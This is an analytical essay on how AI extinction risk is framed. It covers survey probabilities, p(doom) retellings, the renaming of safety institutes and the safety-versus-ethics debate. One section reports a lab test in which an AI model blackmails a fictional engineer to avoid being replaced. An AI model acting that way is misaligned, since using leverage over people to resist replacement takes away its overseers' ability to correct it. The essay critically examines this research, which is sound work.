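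Both stories supply the mechanism that the paperclip story lacked, but the added detail can mislead. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Similarly, each step added to a story about AI can make the ending easier to believe while making the whole story less likely.

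### The blackmail test

Laboratory incidents have an advantage over stories because they actually happened. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company. The researchers gave it emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the test so that the model could do little except accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair. It chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs in which the emails described the new system as more capable but similar in values. When it had other options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email.

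The engineer and the affair were fictional, and the researchers had built the situation to produce such behaviour, but headlines reported that an AI had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The test is still informative, although the 84 per cent rate of blackmail applies only to that situation and is not an estimate of how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic later got similar behaviour from other companies' models, so the result was not limited to one system.

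The meaning of the behaviour is less clear. It looks like the self-preservation that Bostrom predicted, in which a system resists replacement because, once replaced, it could no longer pursue its goal. But the model had also learned from human writing, in which a secret affair mentioned early on usually matters later, and it may have been continuing a familiar plot. A model that acts out such a plot with access to real email could still do harm, though the remedy might lie more in its training data than in its goals. Bostrom had chosen paperclips partly to stop people from imagining machines with human motives, but headlines about this case, the most widely repeated example of 2025, encouraged the simpler reading that the machine was afraid to die.

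## Where do the probabilities of doom come from, and how do they change in retelling?

Claims-makers usually offer a statistic along with an example and a name for the problem. People who warn about AI catastrophe mostly quote probabilities, which they get by asking researchers what they expect.

In *Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001), Joel Best tells readers to ask who produced a figure, why they produced it, what they counted and how. These questions matter most after several people have repeated a figure, because repetition often changes its meaning. Best calls the result a mutant statistic. His worst example began with the Children's Defense Fund, an American charity, which reported that the number of children killed by guns each year had doubled since 1950. A 1995 journal article reported that the number had doubled *every* year since 1950. If one child had been killed in 1950, that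 would have meant about 35 trillion deaths in 1995.

Most changes are harder to spot. A writer attributes respondents' estimates to their whole profession, replaces the outcome they were asked about with a similar one, or leaves out a condition such as a time limit.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In a talk in March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a small research group with ties to the AI safety community. In the summer of 2022, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate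 of 17 per cent.

AI Impacts asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because "extremely bad" is vague, AI Impacts also asked some participants one of two more explicit questions.

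| What respondents gave a probability for | People answering | Median | Share answering 10 per cent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction" | Several hundred | 5% | 48% |
| Progress in AI leading to human extinction or to humanity's "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% | At most half |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 162 | 10% | At least half |

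The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how widely the answers varied here. A quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while the mean was 14 per cent. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), AI Impacts drew each person's answer as a separate column so that readers could see the disagreement.

The median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the question about AI in general. The first should have been lower, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that respondents may have found the more specific story easier to believe, as the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment did. But different people answered the two questions, so the difference may be due to chance. People also prefer round numbers, so a few changed answers could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

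The wording first changed in the survey team's own announcement. Grace (2022) wrote of "extinction" for one explicit question and "x-risk" for the other, although both described the same outcome. Harris and Raskin then dropped "disempowerment", which could mean that people survive without any power over their future, and referred to 162 respondents simply as "AI researchers". A few days later the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein quoted the question about control in full, but then asked who would work on a technology they thought had a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Later that month Harris and Raskin wrote an article for the same newspaper with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They restored the disempowerment in brackets but left out the failure of control, so they attached the 10 per cent figure to something close to the question whose median was 5 per cent. They also described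 the respondents as people behind the leading AI companies, although AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers, wherever they worked.

In April 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind the claim, so half of them is 81 people. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this sort of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by explaining that respondents had not skipped the question. AI Impacts sends most of its questions to a randomly chosen fraction of respondents so that it can ask more questions overall, so the 162 should resemble all 738 respondents. This is a good answer, although in a group that small, chance alone could move a 50 per cent share by about eight points either way. Dividing 81 by the 4,271 people contacted and reporting that 2 per cent of researchers are worried would be a worse mistake than the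 one Mitchell corrected.

### The people who did not reply

Random assignment cannot show whether the 83 per cent who never responded would have answered differently. If worried researchers were keener to take part, the medians would be too high. Grace's best evidence against this comes from the next survey, in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, responded. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents. Among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, the median answer for extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole group. So enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the median, though people who ignore such emails could still differ in ways that nobody has measured.

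Critics interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had other complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the framing of the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she gets too many requests from strangers. She suspected the survey attracted more junior people, and she named conferences on AI and ethics that it left out.

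The median answers in 2023 were 5 per cent for two versions of the extinction question and 10 per cent for the version about control. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so saying that "half" did is roughly right for one wording and too high for another. Most respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, as if they had agreed on a figure. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. This concession matters more for the claim about extinction than the number of respondents does.

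A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Few mentioned extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's article on the survey, answered that the results "suggest not". Intelligibberish then reported the result under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). But the team had asked only what worried researchers most. A researcher who answered "misinformation" may also see a 10 per cent chance of extinction, just as Americans who name inflation as the country's top problem may still fear AI. The response rate was about 4 per cent, so anyone who rejects the AI Impacts surveys because too few people responded has more reason to reject this one.

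The autumn 2026 survey that Sandle reported asked researchers about policy. The majority in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development is recent evidence of unease, but it cannot be used to update the 5 per cent figure, since someone might want a slowdown because of lost jobs or cyberattacks. "Slowing or stopping" also covers both people who want a little more time and people who want to end the work. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 per cent supported it. The two results do not establish a trend, because people can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown. Measuring a trend would require putting the same question to researchers chosen in the same way.

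### What p(doom) leaves out

The shorthand "p(doom)" follows the notation of probability theory, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. The notation is useless until somebody defines A, and "doom" never had a definition. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in December 2023 that a programmer, Tim Tyler, had used the shorthand on LessWrong in 2009 and had purposely left open both the time scale and the meaning of "doom". This did little harm among people who knew each other's views, because they could ask what a friend meant by 20 per cent.

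The term reached a far larger public in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) introduced it to readers with famous estimates: 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 25 per cent from Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton's was for extinction within three decades, but Axios gave no time frame. If the risk were the same every year, 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years would be about 3.5 to 7 per cent over ten. That assumption is unrealistic, but the calculation shows how much an estimate depends on its time frame.

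Other estimates come with conditions. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, keeps that condition and notes that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent with no time frame. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, said one in three within ten years and added that it "depends on what we do next". Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* printed without a time frame. Ranking these people by how worried they are would be meaningless, because they were not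 estimating the same thing.

### Following one number

Evan Hubinger's estimate is easy to trace because the original is short and public. Replying to Jacob Coxon, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues believed AI "could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes a follow-up post, in which he called the risk from present models low and said he feared a future superintelligence produced by AI systems improving themselves. The figure was therefore his personal opinion of the minimum risk from systems that did not yet exist.

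The BBC kept the ten-year limit, judging by the report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), but it merged Hubinger's two sentences into a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read strictly, that is the chance that such an outcome is possible, not the chance that it will happen. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) dropped the time limit from its headline and summary. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) turned one researcher into several in its headline and changed "within the next decade" to "within the decade" in the line below, which a reader could take to mean by 2030.

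*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported Hubinger's lower bound as exactly 10 per cent. Its summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not stated, though the article embedded his post, so readers could check. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) called the estimate "a precise probability" and wrongly described Hubinger as a former employee, which made him appear to be another defector. Another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), was less precise, reporting that researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which could be as low as one in a billion.

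The number changed fairly little in retelling. Many outlets printed Hubinger's own words, and the errors weakened the claim as well as strengthening it. The predicted event changed more in a related story. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano wrote elsewhere that most people could die if that happened. That would be an unprecedented disaster, but not the extinction in the article's title.

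Hubinger had no count or formula that anyone could check, a more basic problem that accurate reporting could not fix. Axios explained that inside a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving the same odds before take-off. Harari, Harris and Raskin had also used an aeroplane comparison. But an engineer's estimate of the chance of a crash rests on test results and millions of earlier flights.

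### Are the numbers worth having?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so in their view only personal judgement remains. A forecaster's good record on ordinary events such as elections does not show that they can tell a 1 per cent risk of extinction from a 0.01 per cent one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a probability it cannot justify to those who disagree.

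In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Grace's *FAQ* cites another result from the same team. When the researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1 on the AI Impacts form, not 5. That is plausible, but it does not explain which of the two answers to believe.

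Grace's main reply is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build more powerful systems is betting that the risk is small enough to accept, whether or not any minister states a number. The surveys also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously. That claim is about what researchers believe, so it does not matter here whether they are good forecasters.

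Grace is right that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Stating a number at least lets others ask what it covers and whether it has changed. That is a reason to state a guess, but not to trust it. Grace says that the results should prompt more careful analysis and that nobody should act on the exact figures. Decisions need more precise estimates when they require people to give up more. Requiring companies to report serious accidents would make sense whether the risk of catastrophe was 0.38 per cent or 10 per cent. A worldwide halt would require giving up far more, so the difference might matter there. Supporters of a halt answer that even 0.38 per cent of eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against that calculation, because even a poor guess gives an alarming answer when multiplied by eight billion.

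### A poll for the sceptics

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He had polled 193 fellows of the main American AI society and got 80 answers, a response rate of 41 per cent, much higher than AI Impacts achieved. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and said that for 92.5 per cent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

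Etzioni had asked experts only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that the data therefore did not support his headline that experts saw no threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had counted him among those experts. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same answers would have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

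Dafoe and Russell then wrote that more than half of respondents to Nick Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The figure also combines two outcomes, and "on balance bad" is much milder than a threat to humanity. It is still better evidence than Etzioni's on the point in dispute, because Bostrom had asked about harm. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump and said that his article had offered unique data, but he did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear.

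Some sceptical figures rest on much less evidence. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald answers "they don't", citing ten AI specialists who replied to that question on a website called Metafact. Eight thought the threat unlikely or extremely unlikely. MacDonald compares the two sides' citation counts at length, adding Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not answered, to the worried side. Citation counts may indicate each person's standing, but ten volunteers are still not a representative sample of the profession.

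## Why has the problem been renamed so often?

Claims-makers need a name for the problem, as well as an example and a statistic. People who accept a name often accept, without noticing, an account of what causes the problem, who should handle it and how. Someone who calls a problem "drunk driving", for example, has already blamed the driver. The danger from advanced AI has had at least eight names since 2001. The table gives an early sponsor of each name, who was not always the first to use it.

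| Name | Early sponsor | Suggested fault | Suggested experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | Badly designed goals | Programmers |
| Existential risk | Nick Bostrom, 2002 | Anything that could end humanity's future | Philosophers, donors, governments |
| Control problem | Bostrom, 2014 | A machine nobody can restrain | Engineers |
| Value alignment | Stuart Russell, 2014 | Goals that differ from human values | AI researchers, ethicists |
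| AI safety | Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents | Machine-learning engineers |
| Notkilleveryoneism | Yudkowsky, by 2023 | A machine that kills everyone | Anyone able to stop it |
| Frontier AI | AI companies and the UK government, 2023 | Unknown abilities of the newest models | Leading companies and their regulators |
| AI security | UK government, 2025 | Hostile use | Police and intelligence agencies |

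### Does wording change opinions?

Experiments suggest that a different name can change how people judge something, even when the thing itself stays the same. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues described decision-making software to 397 people in one study and 622 in another, calling it an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or a "computer program", among other terms. The label affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it.

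Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues ran a better-known experiment on 2,267 Americans, published in 2011. Among Republicans, 44 per cent said that "global warming" had been happening, while 60 per cent said that "climate change" had. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87 per cent for both terms. The researchers also changed the description of temperatures from "going up" to "changing", which is easier to agree with, so the name may not explain the whole difference among Republicans.

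Neither experiment shows whether the public prefers "AI security" to "AI safety". To test this directly, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same proposal, such as compulsory testing of new models, under different names. They should also ask participants which dangers they pictured and whom they would trust to deal with those dangers.

### From friendliness to alignment

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, when the Singularity Institute hoped to build a superintelligent machine itself. The capital F showed that "Friendly" was a technical term for a machine that was benevolent because its designers had given it benevolent goals, rather than one that was merely pleasant to deal with. This definition made the problem a job for programmers, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard soon objected that the institute's guidelines neglected the politics of making AI safe.

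Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers extinction and any other disaster that would permanently wreck humanity's prospects, whatever its cause. Donors could now compare AI with asteroids and engineered plagues, which made concern about AI look less eccentric. But the term also implies a view about the distant future that many people do not hold. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared that view, objects that Bostrom's definition treats a failure to become a technologically advanced civilisation as comparable to extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes a turn in the 2000s from speculative futurism to more rigorous reasoning, during which online communities and research centres settled on a more standard vocabulary.

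The Singularity Institute changed its name in 2013 for a more mundane reason. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, and the institute had agreed to give up its own name so that people would not confuse the two (MIRI, 2013). It chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research. In *March Newsletter*, its director, Muehlhauser (2013), added that the new name suited a shift towards technical research, while the mission remained the same. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records less public outreach and more mathematics from 2013.

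The new name did not refer to danger or to anything else a newcomer might find strange. Supporters do not seem to have minded much. A commenter under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* passed on somebody's suggestion of "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" and thought that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

Bostrom's term "control problem" suggests that somebody has to restrain a machine with its own goals. Russell's "value alignment" describes a machine that needs no restraint because its goals match human values. Critics asked whose values those would be. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano avoided the question by defining an aligned system more narrowly, as one that tries to do what its operator wants. Alignment in this sense is easier to study, but a system that faithfully served a dictator would also count as aligned.

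### Safety and its rivals

By June 2015 MIRI's next director, Soares, was describing its subject as "long-term AI safety". A year later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and five colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, took the phrase "AI safety" to mainstream machine-learning researchers. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to cross a room faster, or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess. The paper mentions superintelligence but argues that researchers can study accidents without invoking such extreme scenarios, so a doctoral student could now work on the subject without defending a prediction about human extinction.

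The word "safety" also caused problems. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* points out that developers can already build systems that are safe in the sense that they will not destroy the world. The hard part is building one that is also powerful enough to matter. Meanwhile, other people were using "AI safety" for child protection, bias or jobs.

The essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes its writer's 2021 doctoral thesis, which reported that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential danger. The writer also recalls a researcher who said more recently, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and who might have said the opposite five years before. The reputations of the two terms had reversed, so some researchers were probably choosing between them based on which people each term associated them with, not just for precision.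 In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay, one reader wanted to bring back "friendliness", arguing that an ant needs a far more powerful creature to be friendly to ants, however well "aligned" that creature is.

Yudkowsky, who thought that others had made both words meaningless, began promoting "AI notkilleveryoneism". The name clearly did not refer to work on biased hiring software, but it was clumsy and sounded like a joke, and few people adopted it. Some people who shared much of the concern objected that they were not confident a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. The name would have excluded those who feared that humanity would survive but lose all its power, an outcome that "existential risk" had covered.

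"Friendly", "aligned" and "safe" all describe the machine, not the company that chose to build it. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) make a related criticism in *Creating certainty where there is none*, arguing that influential technology commentators attribute agency to AI and obscure the role of the people who develop it.

"Frontier AI" comes closer to naming the companies. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and governments adopted the term for the most capable general-purpose models. It gave regulators a small group of companies to focus on and reassured the rest of the industry that new rules would not apply to them. It also left out older and narrower systems that were already making decisions about people. Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at Edinburgh, argued in 2024 that policymakers should reject the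 term, partly because the image of a frontier comes from colonial conquest.

### Britain's institute

The British body that tests advanced AI had four names in 22 months. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the last change at the Munich Security Conference.

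In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The same press release ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. eWeek called this a significant departure, because the government had launched the institute to "explore all the risks", including social harms. The remit shrank on paper, but Hogarth's account fits the early practice better, since the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 already included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

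The government did not drop extinction or loss of control. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also cited a warning that danger might come from criminals who misuse models and also "from the models themselves". In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on the second danger. It has since published experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a subject not closely related to weapons or fraud. It also found that recent open-weight models perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

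For people worried about catastrophe, the new name mostly described existing priorities, and it may have protected those priorities by making the work sound like defence, but people worried about discrimination lost an institute that had at least promised to look at it.

AI Now (2025), a research organisation critical of the industry, saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The press release describes the partnership as a way to assess risks. That differs from putting AI into military systems, though expertise gained for one purpose can serve the other. The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services. A different government unit had made this agreement, but the deal gave ministers a commercial interest in a company whose models the institute tests.

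The institute depended on the companies before it was renamed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge it highly effective, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. To judge whether companies have captured the institute, one would examine its terms of access, which were the same when its name included "Safety".

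### The American institute

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives an openly political reason. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The next day, Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

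CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangerous abilities. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. But Lutnick also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which gives it a reason not to embarrass those companies. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Loss of control to a future superintelligence is hard to demonstrate in advance, and Lutnick, unlike Kyle, did not mention it.

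More damaging changes came in 2026, most of them before the centre changed its name again that autumn. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre hired a director in April and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. According to two anonymous former officials, its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political appointees could alter or mute the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

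The charge of dilution is therefore much stronger in the United States than in Britain, but the evidence for it is the missing reports and the vacant director's post, not the change of name. Both bodies had dropped "Safety" from their names by mid-2025, so the names alone would not have shown how differently the two were about to develop.

### From Safety to Action to Impact

Governments also renamed the international summits on AI. Britain's meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was the AI Safety Summit. The next, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "Safety", although 16 companies promised there to publish plans for handling severe risks. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

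After the Seoul summit, the agenda changed along with the summit titles. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, which was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the text did not do enough to address national security. Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". At the New Delhi summit, one of the seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI".

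The hosts had a reasonable answer to the charge of dilution, which was that the summits now included more countries. Only 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley declaration, while more than 80 endorsed the one in New Delhi. Many of the newcomers needed computers, data and trained staff more urgently than assurance that a Californian company could control its next model. But including more countries did not require weaker commitments on safety, and neither later summit produced an equivalent of the companies' promises in Seoul. Some safety work did continue. The International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley and which Yoshua Bengio leads, kept "Safety" in its title.

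### "Super Intelligence"

President Trump, meanwhile, wanted a new name for the technology itself. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that he could not stand the word "artificial". On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that American documents would say "Super Intelligence" instead. An executive order a week later instructed federal agencies to use the new term and not to acknowledge the old one. In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

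Officials complied quickly. The day after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology updated its AI web page, which dates from 2017 and is now headed *Super intelligence*. The institute's CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who asked whether AI had caused a nationwide halt to flights. Elon Musk said he would rename his AI business, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on a call with investors. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

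Trump's stated reasons concern prestige. The order calls "superintelligence" a better description of the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and Hendrix connects the term with the administration's wish to dominate the field. Nothing in these statements suggests that Trump meant to confuse people who warn of catastrophe, but those people have lost a useful distinction. The signatories of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence meant a future system more capable than any human. In an American government document, the word now covers anything that officials used to call AI, including spam filters.

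## Which harms count as the AI problem, and who owns it?

Claims-makers can take a problem that the public already accepts and argue that it includes some further condition, so that the same name covers more harms. Joel Best calls this domain expansion. *Beyond Case Studies* (Best, 2015) gives the example of child abuse. In the 1960s, American doctors drew wide attention to small children whose parents had beaten them. Once people agreed that child abuse was wrong, campaigners could argue that neglect, sexual exploitation and emotional cruelty were child abuse too. They still had to show that each of these harmed children, but they could build on existing concern.

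Advocates may also expand a problem's definition deliberately, starting with one that almost everyone accepts and widening it after they have won. Best notes that opponents sometimes anticipate this and warn that a modest claim is meant to lead to broader ones.

People who fear that AI could cause extinction now also make claims about jobs, children's chatbots and data centres, while those who already cared about these issues have begun to describe them as urgently as others describe extinction.

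### Extinction and electricity bills

The Future of Life Institute has worked on extreme risks since 2014, but it now often talks about more familiar ones. In a March 2026 press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, accused AI companies of harming children. He also said they were about to eliminate jobs and hand extraordinary power to a few billionaires, but his statement did not mention extinction.

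Three weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez moved the other way, proposing a halt to new American data centres until the country had safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment, according to Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. These are ordinary aims for politicians of the left, but at the launch Sanders also called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", as NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports. In the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez listed government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, then asked for laws to address the "existential harm AI poses to our society". The draft bill from the Office of Senator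 Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2023 Pause letter and cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Data centres are unusual in connecting the two concerns, because a moratorium on them would limit both local electricity demand and the computing power available for larger models. Its supporters may still want different things. A resident worried about bills might accept a data centre if the company paid for its own power station, while someone who fears extinction would object wherever it was built and whoever paid for the electricity.

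In the November 2026 midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" in a Senate speech in which he also demanded a ban on superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports the result alongside two polls. In a Gallup poll, 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and in a Politico poll, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Many people presumably hold both views, but neither poll shows that people oppose data centres because they think AI could destroy humanity.

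### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers were arguing over what the AI problem includes long before politicians joined in. The fields of AI safety and AI ethics are the main rivals for what Gusfield calls ownership of the problem, the authority to define it.

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Humans losing control of very capable AI, possibly to the point of extinction | Bias, surveillance, misinformation, exploited workers, environmental costs |
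| Usual diagnosis | Nobody knows how to give such systems the right goals | Companies and governments build existing inequality into their systems |
| Typical experts | Machine-learning researchers, philosophers, forecasters | Social scientists, lawyers, computer scientists who study fairness, people who have been harmed |
| Typical evidence | Theoretical arguments, forecasts, laboratory tests | Audits of working systems, documented cases, testimony |
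| Typical remedies | Alignment research, limits on the most powerful systems | Legal accountability, fairer design, refusal to build or use harmful systems |

The table simplifies the two camps, which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe in *Views on AI aren't binary* as stereotypes that many researchers do not fit. Both camps distrust the companies' commitment to responsible AI and support many of the same regulations. They differ most over how likely AI is to escape control. Many in AI safety think this will eventually become possible unless somebody prevents it, while many in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. People in AI safety also tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, whereas people in AI ethics give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Because of this difference in values,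 two researchers who agreed on the odds of a catastrophe might still spend a grant differently.

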